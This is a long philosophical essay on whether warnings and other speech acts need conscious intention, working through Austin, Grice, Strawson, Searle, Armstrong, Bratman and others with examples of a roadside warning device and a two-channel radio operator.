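# Whether communicative acts require conscious intention or can be explained by objectives

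## How communication came to be explained by intentions, 1955–1969

A speech act, or illocutionary act, is an act such as asserting, warning or promising, which a speaker can perform by saying that he is performing it and meaning it. For example, "I warn you that the bridge is out" is a warning if the speaker means it as one. Since the late 1950s, most philosophers have explained these acts by what the speaker intends to bring about in a hearer. This leaves open whether those intentions have to be conscious. If they do, an agent without consciousness may produce sentences without ever performing a speech act.

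Suppose a flood has carried away a bridge. A roadside system detects an approaching car and plays "The bridge is out" over a loudspeaker to get the driver to stop. The system has no conscious experience. The driver believes the message and brakes. Has the system warned him?

Ordinary usage won't settle the matter. People say that dark clouds warn of rain, and nobody thinks that clouds perform speech acts.

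"Consciousness" also has more than one sense, and the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to burn one's tongue on hot coffee. A state is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. A lorry driver who knows that a bridge carries ten tonnes can tell his passenger so, work out that his load is too heavy, and turn round. His knowledge is access-conscious whether or not it feels like anything. Block thought that even the same person can have one kind without the other. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's reading, he experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Conversely, the roadside system has no experience, but the reading from its flood sensor may well be available for controlling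 what it does next, and even for a report.

### Austin's three acts

The vocabulary for the question comes from *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the text of lectures that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave at Harvard in 1955. Austin rejected the old assumption that a statement's only purpose is to describe some state of affairs. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not describing one. Austin used examples like this to develop a general classification of the things people do whenever they speak.

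The locutionary act is saying something with a certain sense and reference, here uttering "The bridge is out" and meaning that this particular bridge is impassable. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning, reporting or answering a question. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it. Austin's distinction between warning a man in saying something and getting him to stop by saying it nearly fits the driver's case. The driver has plainly stopped, but whether he was warned is in doubt, and the words alone can't settle it. In Austin's example, "It is going to charge", a hearer may know exactly what the words mean, and which animal the speaker has in view, without knowing whether they are a warning or just a remark.

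For Austin, even a locutionary act requires more than making the right sounds. If a monkey makes a noise indistinguishable from "go", he says, it has not uttered a word, because uttering a word means making a noise as belonging to a vocabulary. He doesn't explain what it takes to make a noise "as" belonging to one. A loudspeaker that emits the right sounds could fail this requirement, and a sceptic about the roadside system might well want to end the argument there.

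Austin adds a condition about the hearer. A speaker has not warned an audience that did not hear him or that took his words in another sense. A successful illocutionary act involves what Austin calls "securing uptake", which generally means getting the hearer to understand both the meaning and the force of the words. The driver appears to meet this condition, since he takes the sentence as a warning.

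Austin openly opposes the idea that the words "I promise" are only the outward sign of an "inward and spiritual act", because he thinks it gives cheats an excuse. A bigamist could say that he didn't inwardly mean his "I do", and a man who refuses to pay a bet could say the same of the bet. In Austin's view, a person who promises with no intention of keeping his word has still promised, though in bad faith. This argument concerns only the intention to keep a promise, so it doesn't show that promising requires no mental state at all. Promising might still require the speaker to intend that the hearer take his words as a promise.

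On Austin's account, an utterance counts as a warning mostly because of convention. He describes the illocutionary act as one done in conformity with a convention, in the way that saying the right words in the right place names a ship. If philosophers had kept this account, intentions and consciousness would have played a much smaller part in the debate over machines.

### Grice's analysis and the cases behind it

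Paul Grice, also at Oxford, began *Meaning* (1957) with two uses of the verb "mean". If spots on the skin mean measles, it makes no sense to add that the patient doesn't have measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but one can add that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the bell nonnatural, and he set out to explain nonnatural meaning.

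C. L. Stevenson had suggested a theory of meaning that didn't appeal to intentions. Roughly, a sign means something if it tends to produce a certain attitude in an audience and that attitude tends to produce the sign in a speaker, with both tendencies due to conditioning in the use of the sign for communication. Grice objected that many people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and many who see them do it conclude that they are going to a dance, but putting on the coat doesn't mean that one is going. If Stevenson excludes this case by appealing to use in communication, his account becomes circular. Grice's other objection, which mattered more for what followed, was that a theory of tendencies gives at best the standard meaning of a sign and leaves out what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion. Philosophers now call this speaker meaning, and Grice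 was inclined to think it the more basic of the two, though he admitted that this was controversial.

Grice first proposes that someone means something by an utterance if he intends it to produce a belief in an audience. But someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will believe its owner did it, also intends to produce a belief, and he hasn't told the detective anything. His scheme works only as long as the detective doesn't see what he is up to. Grice therefore adds that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention behind the utterance.

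Grice's example of Herod shows that this is still too weak. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a platter, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and he intends her to recognise that intention. But he lets her see that John is dead rather than telling her. Grice gives two domestic cases in which someone also openly lets another person see something without telling them: a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, and a father leaves the china his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to find.

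To find what is missing, Grice compares a photograph with a drawing. A man shows Mr X either a photograph of Mr Y being unduly familiar with Mrs X or his own drawing of the scene. The photograph would rouse Mr X's suspicions even if he had found it by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises anyone's intention to inform him. But the drawing would be only a doodle to him unless he took the man to be telling him something. Grice concludes that the speaker must intend the audience's belief to rest partly on their recognising his intention to produce it.

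Together, the conditions imply that a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends the audience to form a belief by recognizing that very intention. This communicative intention is reflexive, meaning that it refers to itself. Grice notes that the self-reference seems paradoxical, but says without argument that it isn't really. He does address one awkward case, the deliberate frown. An onlooker will conclude that the frowner is displeased whether the frown is spontaneous or put on for the onlooker's benefit, so recognizing the intention may seem unnecessary, as it was with the photograph. Grice replies that once the onlooker knows the frown is deliberate, he will believe the frowner is displeased only if he also takes the frown as meant to convey displeasure.

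Requests and orders are explained in the same way, except that the intended effect is on conduct rather than belief. If someone wants to get rid of a greedy visitor, pointing to the door means something, but throwing a pound note out of the window does not. The same difference separates a policeman who stops a car by waving at it from one who stands in its way.

On the flooded road, a system that lowered a steel barrier would stop the car as Grice's policeman does when he stands in its way. A system that plays a sentence is like the policeman who waves only if the driver responds to an aim he recognises. He may instead brake because he has learned that this loudspeaker goes off when the river is high, just as he would trust a gauge. In that case the sentence works on him like the photograph, and any intention behind it is irrelevant. To mean something in Grice's sense, the system would have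 to aim to make him believe that the bridge is out, and to make him believe it because he recognises that aim.

Grice adds two further limits. First, the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention must give them a reason to respond, and not merely cause the response. Suppose a man blushes whenever he recognises a certain grunt as a wish that he should blush. The grunt doesn't mean anything, because blushing isn't within his control. Second, only the speaker's primary intention counts towards what he means. If he tells a man something in order to get him to act, the action he hopes for is not part of what he meant.

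Grice also remarks in passing that a speaker who intends the audience's recognition to play its part assumes there is "some chance" that it will. This ties intending to a belief about one's prospects. D. M. Armstrong's later proposal to replace intentions with objectives bears directly on this point, because an agent can have an objective with little confidence of success.

Grice's closest example to a machine is a traffic light. He is inclined to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but he finds it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the Corporation, meant this by the change. Still, he thinks there is some sort of reference to somebody's intentions. A reader who wants to deny that the roadside system warned anyone could use this to argue that whatever meaning the sentence has comes from the engineers who installed the loudspeaker. That argument is most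 plausible for a light on a timer. It is harder to maintain when the device itself selects the sentence to suit the driver in front of it, a case Grice doesn't discuss.

### Strawson's fourth intention

Grice's paper hardly touches on Austin's question of what makes one utterance a warning and another a mere report. P. F. Strawson, also at Oxford, brought the two together in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964). He argued that Austin's doctrine of convention holds for only some illocutionary acts. An umpire who gives a batsman out relies on a convention beyond the meaning of his words, but someone can warn a skater by saying "The ice over there is very thin" without following any convention for warning.

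What does the work in the skater's case, on his view, is intention of Grice's kind. He restates the analysis with a speaker S, an audience A and a response, which may be a belief, an attitude or an action. Then he argues that it needs one more condition. With his addition, S must intend:

1. to produce the response in A by the utterance;
2. that A recognise the intention to produce the response;
3. that this recognition be at least part of A's reason for the response;
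4. that A recognise S's intention that A recognise the intention to produce the response.

The fourth condition was added to deal with a counterexample. S wants A to believe something, so he arranges convincing-looking evidence for it where A is bound to find it. A is watching him do this, and S knows it, but A doesn't know that S knows. A can see that the evidence is fake. He can also see that S wants him to hold the belief, and since he trusts S not to want this unless the belief were true, he comes to hold it. S intends to produce the belief, intends A to recognise that intention, and intends the recognition to be A's reason for believing. By Grice's conditions S has meant something, yet A thinks he is spying on S and doesn't think S is telling him anything. S hides his wish that A should see through the arrangement, and the fourth condition requires him to want A to recognise that wish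 as well.

Strawson uses this complex form of intention to make the link with uptake. A understands an utterance by taking S to have an intention of this form, and understands it correctly if S does have it. In the standard case, then, to say something with illocutionary force is to have such an intention. The intended response also helps to distinguish one force from another. A speaker who informs a driver that the bridge is out intends him to believe it. A speaker who warns him also intends him to be on his guard, and intends him to recognise both aims. On this account, a roadside system that merely made the driver believe the bridge was out, so that he would stop, would at most have informed him.

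Strawson limits the scope of the account. A man can make a bequest even if nobody ever reads the will, so aiming at uptake is part of the standard case but not of every case. Some acts also exist only within a set of rules. A card player who says "redouble" without meaning to redouble may still have done so, and Strawson says that in such cases forms can take charge without the intention. He treats these cases as deviant, and observes that a player who kept doing this would not be asked to play again. Warnings about ice and bridges need no rule-governed procedure, so there is no form to take charge when the intention is missing.

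### Searle, understanding, and the threat of a regress

John Searle, a student of Austin's, also began from Grice. Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, calls Grice's analysis a useful start and illustrates it with two ways of getting someone to believe that one is French. One can speak French all the time and show wild enthusiasm for de Gaulle, or one can simply say that one is French. Only the second way relies on the hearer's recognising what one is trying to do. But Searle objects that the analysis leaves out the role of the words' meaning. He imagines an American soldier, captured by Italian troops, who wants them to take him for a German officer. The soldier recites the one line of German he remembers, from a poem about the land where the lemon trees bloom, and hopes his captors will think he is telling them that he is a German officer. He has the intentions that Grice requires,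 but he doesn't mean "I am a German officer" by that line. Searle therefore adds that a speaker who uses words literally must intend the hearer to recognise his intention in virtue of the rules for using those words.

In 1965 Searle still described a typical assertion as an attempt to convince the hearer, but he gave up this view in his book *Speech Acts* (1969). A person can state something and mean it without caring whether anyone believes him, and a person who says "hello" isn't trying to make anyone believe or do anything in particular. Belief and action are what Austin called perlocutionary effects. Searle now held that the effect that belongs to meaning something is only that the hearer understands what the speaker is saying and with what force. Strawson had already described an official who gives out information in a "take it or leave it" spirit, overtly indifferent to whether people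 accept it. Facione likewise objected, in a thesis on meaning, that an analysis like Grice's tries to explain meaning by perlocutionary intentions.

The change affects the roadside case. If the intended effect is understanding, the system can mean something without aiming to produce a belief in the driver, and its aim of stopping him does not by itself make it mean anything. It must aim for him to understand, and to do so by recognising that aim. In one way this is a smaller demand than Grice's, because a speaker who is understood has already succeeded, but it is no easier for a very simple device to meet.

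Searle's revision did not address a difficulty in Strawson's paper. If S can satisfy three conditions while hiding something from A, it seems that a cleverer S could satisfy four while hiding a higher-order intention. The obvious repair is to add a fifth intention, that A recognise the fourth, and then a sixth. Strawson anticipated this problem, conceding that he had no proof that his list was complete and that a regressive series of intentions seemed possible. He didn't think such a series was necessarily objectionable, but he called the matter "logically embarrassing".

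In his book *Meaning* (1972), Stephen Schiffer responded to the threatened regress of intentions with the idea of mutual knowledge. Two people mutually know something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that he knows it, and so on without end. Schiffer argued that this is an everyday condition. For example, two people sit facing each other across a table with a candle on it. Each sees the candle and sees that the other is looking at it with open eyes. From these facts, either can work out as many of the further steps as he likes. On this approach, a speaker's intentions are open when he intends that he and his hearer mutually know the facts that reveal them, so there is no need to add intentions one by one. David Lewis had independently arrived at a similar notion, common knowledge, in 1969. Loar (1972), in *Sentence meaning*, adopted Schiffer's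 definition because of the counterexamples to Grice's. Warner (2025), in *Gricean Theories of Reference*, still sets out Grice's three intentions and then follows Schiffer in adding a condition of common knowledge.

Mutual knowledge does not require a conscious thought for each thing known. Nobody at the candlelit table runs through an endless series of thoughts about what the other knows. If mutual knowledge required that, no two people would have it, and no speaker could satisfy Schiffer's account. So a good deal of what the theory ascribes to speakers must be available to them without conscious thought. This does not show that a creature with no conscious states could have such knowledge, since the diners are conscious throughout, and perhaps that is what makes the further steps available to them.

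### What Grice said about awareness

In the last three pages of his 1957 paper, Grice dealt with the obvious objection that people don't go about having thoughts this complex. He disclaimed any wish to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he said that explicitly formulated linguistic intentions are "no doubt comparatively rare". Neither remark amounts to a denial that communicative intentions must be conscious, though both could be mistaken for one.

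Grice says that speakers rarely formulate their intentions explicitly. A speaker who does, by declaring beforehand how he will use a word or asking himself how to get something across, has what Grice calls a conscious "plan". Most utterances involve no such plan, but in his view their speakers still mean something by them. A speaker can therefore have a communicative intention without rehearsing it in words or images, though this doesn't show that the intention is unconscious, let alone that something with no experience could have one. Grice never considers whether something with no experience could have such an intention. He also says that he doesn't hope to solve any philosophical puzzles about intending, only to show that using the word to explain meaning causes no special difficulty.

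Grice doesn't treat a conscious plan as decisive, even when the speaker has one. It is fairly strong evidence of what the speaker meant, but a man who has announced that he will use a familiar expression in an unfamiliar way may slip back into the familiar use. Grice gives a parallel outside language, in which a man plans to throw a letter in the dustbin but takes it to the post instead. As he lifts his hand, he realizes what he is doing, and he may say either that he didn't intend to do this at all or that he must have been intending to post it.

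When there is no plan to go by, Grice offers the following criteria for saying what someone intended:

- General usage. We hold a speaker to intend what people normally convey by the words, and we want a good reason before accepting that he departed from it, for example that he had never known the usage or had forgotten it. In the same way we presume that people intend the normal consequences of what they do.
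- Context and purpose. Where an utterance could be taken in several ways, we ask which would be relevant to the rest of what the speaker is saying and doing, or would fit a purpose he obviously has. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. If a man has just put a cigarette in his mouth, we know why his hand goes to his pocket.
- The speaker's own answer afterwards. In some cases we ask him. In a few hard ones, such as a philosopher explaining an unclear passage in one of his own works, the answer isn't based on memory and is more like a decision about how to take the words.

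From the likeness between these criteria and the ones for ordinary action Grice infers that linguistic intentions are very like nonlinguistic ones.

Much of this could apply to the roadside system. People normally say "The bridge is out" to convey that a bridge is out, the sentence is relevant to the flood and the approaching car, and it serves an obvious end. If the system can answer questions, one could even ask it afterwards what it intended. But Grice was describing how people ascribe intentions to other people, whose capacity to intend nobody doubts. If his criteria are only evidence of which intention someone has, they presuppose that he can have intentions, so they can't establish that the system can. If meeting the criteria is all there is to having an intention, the system may have a fair claim to one. Grice's text can be read either way, and he probably hadn't chosen between the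 readings, since he declared no ambition to explain intending.

### Whether any clause mentions consciousness

Most of the analysis does not require the speaker to have conscious experience. The belief that Grice's speaker aims to produce, the understanding that Searle's aims to produce, and the recognition of the speaker's intention are all states of the hearer. The requirement that the belief or understanding rest on that recognition concerns how the effect comes about. The speaker must have aims about what someone else will recognise, and many devices and animals may be unable to form such aims. The difficulty would lie in how much they can represent, which is a separate matter from whether they experience anything. Searle's clause about rules and Schiffer's about mutual knowledge require knowledge, but neither mentions what it is like to have that knowledge.

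Strawson is the best candidate for an exception. He says that the intentions in a speech act have "essential avowability", and he grounds the speaker's ability to make his meaning explicit in the authority with which people can speak of their own intentions. To avow an intention, one presumably has to be able to report it, which comes close to access consciousness. But Strawson uses the phrase to exclude insinuation, in which the audience is supposed only to suspect the speaker's intention. Someone who insinuates may be fully aware of what he intends, but he can't avow it without spoiling the insinuation. Avowability in this sense is openness towards the hearer, and even if one takes it to include a capacity for self-report, it doesn't involve experience.

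The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines a speech act as one that a speaker can perform by speaker meaning that he is doing so. It gives the example of a sleeper who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" and has promised nothing. That verdict seems right, but the sleeper presumably lacks both waking awareness and any intention to communicate, so the example can't show which absence explains why he hasn't promised.

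That leaves the verb "intends", which governs every clause in Grice and Strawson. Schiffer's version also relies partly on "knows", which raises a similar question. If intending something requires consciousness, as Searle's later theory of intention implies, then all these conditions do too, and the roadside system stopped a car without warning anybody. That premise has to come from a theory of intention, because nothing in the account of communication from 1957 to 1969 supplies it.

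## Objectives in place of intentions, 1971–1992

The accounts of communication that Grice, Strawson and Searle had given by 1969 left open what it takes to have an intention. In *Meaning and Communication* (1971), the Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong suggested replacing intentions with objectives. According to Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, Armstrong argued that a person can have the objective of doing something with little confidence that she can do it, but can't intend to do it with so little confidence. On this argument, a theory that requires speakers to have intentions is needlessly demanding, and Grice's analysis explains speech acts just as well with objectives.

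Green and Michel group objectives with desires, plans and intentions, which represent the world as something to be changed, whereas beliefs and memories represent it as already being a certain way. An objective is an aim that the agent represents, which is more than a goal requires. A heat-seeking missile has a goal, since it corrects its course until it reaches the target, but we can explain its flight without supposing that it represents anything. An objective must also differ from a mere desire, and the natural difference is that an objective guides what the agent does. Someone indoors may want the rain to stop, but stopping it isn't her objective if that desire doesn't affect what she does.

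Suppose a woman on a riverbank sees a canoeist heading for a weir and shouts "Weir!" into a strong wind. She thinks he probably won't hear. If we put "objective" for "intention" in Grice's clauses, she means something by her shout if she has the objective:

1. that the canoeist come to believe that there is a weir ahead;
2. that he recognise that she has this objective;
3. that he come to believe it partly because he recognises this.

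Strawson's fourth clause, which excluded hidden aims, can be restated in terms of objectives in the same way. The account still distinguishes telling from showing, because the canoeist's belief still has to rest on his recognising her objective. The change also makes the hearer's task slightly easier, because he has to see that she is trying to tell him about a weir but needn't have a view on whether she expected to succeed.

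Bennett (1973), in *The Meaning-Nominalist Strategy*, loosened a different part of Grice's wording. His speaker still intends to produce a belief, but she relies on the hearer's recognition to produce it, whereas Grice's speaker intends the recognition to produce it. Bennett doesn't say that doubt was his reason, but reliance does seem to tolerate some doubt, since a climber may rely on his only rope while wondering whether it will hold. Bennett also said that readers who think creatures without language can't really have beliefs or intentions could take both words in a "suitably enfeebled" sense without affecting his argument. If he was right, Grice's analysis depends less on the full notion of intention than its wording suggests.

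### How much confidence an intention requires

Armstrong's argument works only if intending requires confidence, and philosophers disagree about how much. The strong form of the success-belief requirement is that a person who intends to do something believes she will do it. The weak form is that she doesn't believe success is impossible. A man who runs for the last train with no belief either way about whether he will catch it meets the weak requirement but not the strong one.

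Ordinary speech gives the strong form some support. In *Uncertainty and Intention*, Lennertz (2023) imagines that your roommate says you are out of eggs and you reply, "I will go to the store today." The reply has the form of a prediction, but you use it to announce an intention. Several philosophers have taken this to suggest that intending to do something involves believing you will do it, or even that the intention and the belief are the same state.

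Grice defended the strong form in "Intention and Uncertainty", in the British Academy's *Philosophical Lectures* for 1971, the year of Armstrong's paper. In his example, a man tells a friend that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. The friend objects that he should have said that he intended to go if he wasn't in prison, or that he would probably be going, or that he hoped or aimed to go. Grice agrees with the friend. On his view, then, the man can still say that he aims to go, and "aim" is very close to Armstrong's "objective".

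The strong form required Grice to explain where the man's belief that he will go comes from. The man can't have inferred it from ordinary evidence, as he might infer that it will rain, because his going is up to him. Nor can he believe it just because he wants to go, or intending would be a kind of wishful thinking. Grice's solution was roughly to divide intending into two parts. The man wills that he go, and he accepts that he will go as a result of willing it. The first part alone is an attitude that moves him towards the concert and implies nothing about his chances. So Grice's account of intending already contained something much like an objective, which he could have used in his account of meaning.

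Robert Audi requires slightly less than Grice. He holds that someone who intends to achieve something by an action must at least think the action will probably achieve it. Otherwise, he only hopes to achieve it. If I think it very unlikely that driving to the station will help a stranded motorist, I can hope to help him by driving there, but I can't intend to. Similarly, Audi says that Sarah, a poor shot who fires at a fox with little expectation of hitting it, and hits it, hoped to hit it but didn't intend to.

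An unsigned critique of Audi on the website Hist-Analytic describes a tail-gunner in the Second World War who fires at an enemy plane but doubts that he can bring it down. He believes that he is almost out of ammunition and that his own plane is low on fuel. As he fires, he discovers that he has plenty of ammunition and a spare tank, and he sees smoke coming from his target. On Audi's account he has just acquired an intention to shoot the plane down, although he is doing nothing different. Audi could accept this, since a guess can become a belief without any change in what the guesser is doing, and perhaps a hope can become an intention in the same way. But where the gunner points the gun and when he stops shooting depend on the same aim before and after his discovery, so it is hard to see what the new intention would explain.

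An argument for the weak form came out of a dispute about reference. Keith Donnellan argued in 1966 that a speaker can refer to someone as "the man drinking a martini" even if the man's glass contains only water. Alfred MacKay objected that this let speakers use any words to refer to anything, like Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who says "glory" and means "a nice knock-down argument". Woodfield's *On Referring Referentially* puts their exchange at the centre of the debate over whether a speaker's intentions help determine what he refers to.

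Donnellan replied in 1968 that people can't form intentions at will, because intentions are tied to expectations. An ordinary adult can't flap his arms with the intention of flying, since he knows it won't work. Humpty Dumpty had no reason to expect Alice to understand "glory" in his sense, so he couldn't have intended her to. Donnellan added that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", he might be guilty of arrogance, but he would mean that he had produced a knock-down argument, because readers of the dispute would understand him. The weak requirement therefore helps Grice's theory by preventing speakers from meaning whatever they like by any words they choose.

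### The speaker who doubts

Under the strong requirement, the woman on the bank means something by "Weir!" only if she intends the canoeist to form a belief. According to Grice's lecture, she can intend this only if she believes that he will form it. The wind is strong and she doesn't believe that, so she means nothing by her shout. If warning someone in this way requires meaning something, she also can't warn him, even if the wind drops, he hears her and he turns the canoe in time. That can't be right. People who call out in storms or send distress signals very often doubt that anyone will hear, and it would be strange if they communicated only when they expected to be heard.

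Grice's 1957 paper doesn't have this consequence by itself, because its "some chance" of success fits the weak requirement. The problem arises in 1971, when Grice adopts a stricter requirement for intending. Searle's change, by which the speaker aims only to be understood, doesn't solve it, because the woman doubts that the canoeist will hear her at all and so also doubts that he will understand.

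Grice could borrow a reply from the concert-goer's friend. Just as the man could have said that he intended to go if he wasn't in prison, the woman could intend that the canoeist believe her if he hears her. She may be quite sure that he will believe her if he hears her. But this was probably true before she spoke, since the canoeist was already someone who would believe a shout of "Weir!" if he heard one, so she can't be shouting in order to make it true. She is shouting so that he will actually hear and believe her, which is what she doubts.

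### Trying without expecting to succeed

Most of Grice's critics have rejected the strong requirement. In "Intending" (1978), Donald Davidson describes a man who presses hard on a page to produce ten legible carbon copies. The man is not confident that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is certainly producing the copies intentionally. Davidson also explains the concert conversation differently. Someone who says flatly that he intends to go leads others to expect him, so he ought to mention the police. If he leaves them out, his remark is misleading but not false. This seems the better reading, because a man can lie awake on Monday worrying that the police will stop him from doing what he intends to do on Tuesday.

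A defender of the strong requirement can reply that the carbon copier intends to press hard and only hopes to make ten copies. On this view, if he succeeds, he has made the copies intentionally without having intended to make them. Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people do sometimes act intentionally in this way. He wasn't defending the strong requirement, since he thought that someone could intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home without believing that he would, if he knew how absent-minded he became on his bicycle.

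Bratman imagines an ambidextrous man playing two video games at once. Each game has a target that is hard to hit. The games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, and if he is about to hit both at the same moment, the games shut down. He knows all this, and he goes for both targets because it improves his chance of hitting one. Suppose he hits the left-hand target. He wanted to hit it, he was trying to, and he used his skill, so he hit it intentionally. If hitting it intentionally requires intending to hit it, then he intended to hit it. He was going for the right-hand target in the same way, so he intended to hit that one too. He would then have two intentions that he knows he can't carry out together. For Bratman this would be irrational, because intentions are parts of plans, and a person's plans have to be consistent with one another given what he believes. But the player has done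 nothing foolish, so Bratman concludes that he didn't intend to hit either target. In each game, a "guiding desire" to hit the target controlled his aim.

In a 2008 paper, Richard Holton still described the player as having intentions, but argued that intention can be partial, just as there is partial belief between believing something and disbelieving it. On his account, an agent partially intends something when it is one of several alternative routes by which she is pursuing the same end. She has to regard each route as a live possibility, but she needn't be able to take them all. The player therefore partially intends to hit each target, and he isn't irrational to do so.

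Ludwig (1992), in *Impossible Doings*, rejected even the weak requirement. He held that a person can intend to do what she believes is impossible, and that any acceptable theory of intention has to explain how. Philosophers who agree describe a driver who turns the key although he is convinced the car can't start, or a rescuer who keeps trying to revive a swimmer he believes can't be saved. These cases are somewhat weak evidence, because the driver may only want to satisfy a passenger who told him to try, and the rescuer may be less certain than he would admit. But if the swimmer revives, it does seem absurd to say that the rescuer hadn't intended to revive her.

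Fred Adams objected that if trying requires no belief about whether success is possible, nothing makes an attempt an attempt at one thing rather than another. Someone could then try to fly across the Atlantic by typing out the abstract of an article. In *Trying the Impossible*, Ludwig (1995) answered that clear examples show people trying and intending to do what they think impossible, and that his view could provide the explanation Adams demanded.

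A test Bennett had proposed for creatures without language suggests one way to answer it. To decide whether an animal meant to frighten him or only to make him run away, Bennett asks how it would have acted if he had been visibly unable to run. A similar question applies to the rescuer. If he had seen that the swimmer's airway was blocked, he would have cleared it, and if she had started to breathe, he would have stopped. His movements depend at every point on what would revive her, whatever he thinks of her chances, whereas the typist's keystrokes don't depend on anything to do with flying.

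Grice's theory also requires that a speaker can intend what someone else will do, which one might doubt. Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, argues that we can intend other people's actions even when we believe that we don't control them. If nothing like this were true, the woman could intend only her own shout, and even a speaker with no doubts could never intend a hearer to recognise anything.

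### A warning on two channels

An operator has to tell a convoy that the bridge ahead is out. She can broadcast on two radio channels, A and B. The relay can pass on only one of the two messages, and in bad weather it will probably pass on neither. She gives each channel a 20% chance of getting the message through. She is confident that the convoy will understand a message if it arrives.

Since the two messages can't both get through, their chances add up. There is a 40% chance that one arrives and a 60% chance that neither does. Using both channels doubles her chance of reaching the convoy, so it is sensible to do so. The views differ about what she intends.

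| View | To get through on channel A (20%) | To get through on one channel or the other (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong requirement (Grice's lecture) | Doesn't intend it | Doesn't intend it |
| Audi | Only hopes | Only hopes |
| Weak requirement (Donnellan) | Can intend it | Can intend it |
| Bratman | Has a guiding desire, no intention | Can intend it |
| Holton | Partially intends it | Can intend it |
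| Ludwig | Can intend it | Can intend it |
| Armstrong | Has it as an objective | Has it as an objective |

Everyone can agree that if neither message arrives, she has only tried to warn the convoy, because Austin was surely right that nobody warns an audience that hears nothing. The disagreement is about the 40% of cases in which a message does arrive. Suppose the drivers receive the message on channel A, understand it and stop. Grice's analysis of meaning, combined with his strong requirement, implies that she meant nothing by the message and hasn't warned them. Suppose also that a colleague who wrongly believes that channel A never fails sends the drivers the same sentence on that channel, and they stop. On this account, he has warned them and she hasn't, although the only relevant difference is that she has a more accurate view of the radio.

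Better odds wouldn't fully solve the problem for the strong requirement. If each channel had a 45% chance, the chance that one message arrived would be 90%, and we might well say that she believed she would get through. She would then intend to get through on one channel or the other, but not on A in particular or on B in particular. Grice's clauses apply to what a speaker intends by an utterance, and she wouldn't believe that either broadcast alone would have the effect she wanted. A defender of the strong requirement would have to count the two broadcasts as one utterance.

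The weak requirement has its own difficulty here. She can intend to get through on A and also intend to get through on B, because neither is impossible. But if two intentions always combine into an intention to do both, she also intends to get through on both channels, which she knows is impossible. A defender of the weak requirement must either deny that intentions always combine this way or follow Bratman and say that she doesn't intend to get through on either channel in particular. Ludwig's view permits her to intend the impossible, but even he needn't say that she intends to get through on both, since one message would be enough for her.

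Bratman's verdict about channel A does not undermine the theory of meaning, because Grice's clauses require the sender to intend an effect on the convoy, whatever route the message takes. On Bratman's view, she can intend that effect with a 40% chance of success, so when the message arrives, she has warned the convoy.

### Whether an objective is an intention under another name

If Davidson is right, the woman on the bank intends the canoeist to believe her, and no new word is needed. Armstrong preferred objectives because one can have them with little confidence, but the weak form of the requirement allows the same for intentions. So his argument, as Green and Michel report it, depends on the strong form or something close to it, such as Audi's view. Anyone who rejects both can treat "objective" as a new name for an intention that the agent doubts she will carry out.

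A variation on the operator's case gives a better reason for distinguishing objectives from intentions. Suppose two convoys are approaching the bridge from different sides, one listening on A and the other on B, and the relay can still carry only one message. She broadcasts on both. The convoy on A hears her, understands and stops, so she has surely warned it. But on Bratman's view she can't have intended both convoys to learn about the bridge, because she knew that only one could. Since she had no more reason to favour one than the other, she didn't intend the convoy on A in particular to learn about it either. At most she intended that one or the other would. Grice's analysis requires an intention directed at the hearer, so it implies that she meant nothing by her message to the drivers who heard it. Restating the analysis in terms of objectives avoids this result, because she had the objective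 of informing each convoy.

The problem would arise even if she were confident of warning somebody. Suppose she were certain that exactly one message would arrive, with a 50% chance for each. She still couldn't intend, in Bratman's sense, to warn both people. Objectives differ from intentions here because a sensible person can have two objectives that she knows she can't both achieve. This difference supports Armstrong's case for objectives better than the reason that Green and Michel report.

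Hugh McCann rejected this kind of move in "Settled Objectives and Rational Constraints" (1991). He argued that an intention gives an agent a settled objective, which guides what she thinks about and what she does. If the video-game player does not intend to hit either target, some other state must provide that objective, and it will be subject to the same demands of consistency. If it is irrational to have two intentions that one knows to conflict, it must be just as irrational to have two such objectives. On McCann's view, describing the player as having objectives instead of intentions therefore solves nothing, and we may as well say that he intends to hit each target.

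McCann has a point that the operator's aim of informing the convoy guides her action. Her words on channel A, and her repeating them until someone answers, depend on that aim just as they would if she fully intended to inform it. But for Bratman, intentions also give people something to plan around. The operator can't plan on having stopped the convoy on A, and it would be reckless to send home the policeman waiting to block its road. She also wouldn't be going back on anything if she lost channel A and put all her effort into B. Her objective governs the broadcast and almost nothing after it. That seems to me a real difference from a settled intention, though a philosopher who calls both of them intentions isn't mistaken about what she does or thinks.

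Recent work on whether intention implies belief has reached much the same choice. After the Sunday case, Lennertz considers a busy Friday when you are out of eggs again and say, "I will probably go to the store today." He argues that the sentence directly expresses only high confidence that you will go. A predictable sleepwalker could say it about where his nap will take him, without expressing any intention. But on Friday you also seem to express something like an intention, and you already have some of the duties that go with one. For example, if you know you need your car to get to the store, you would be at fault for lending it to a friend for the day.

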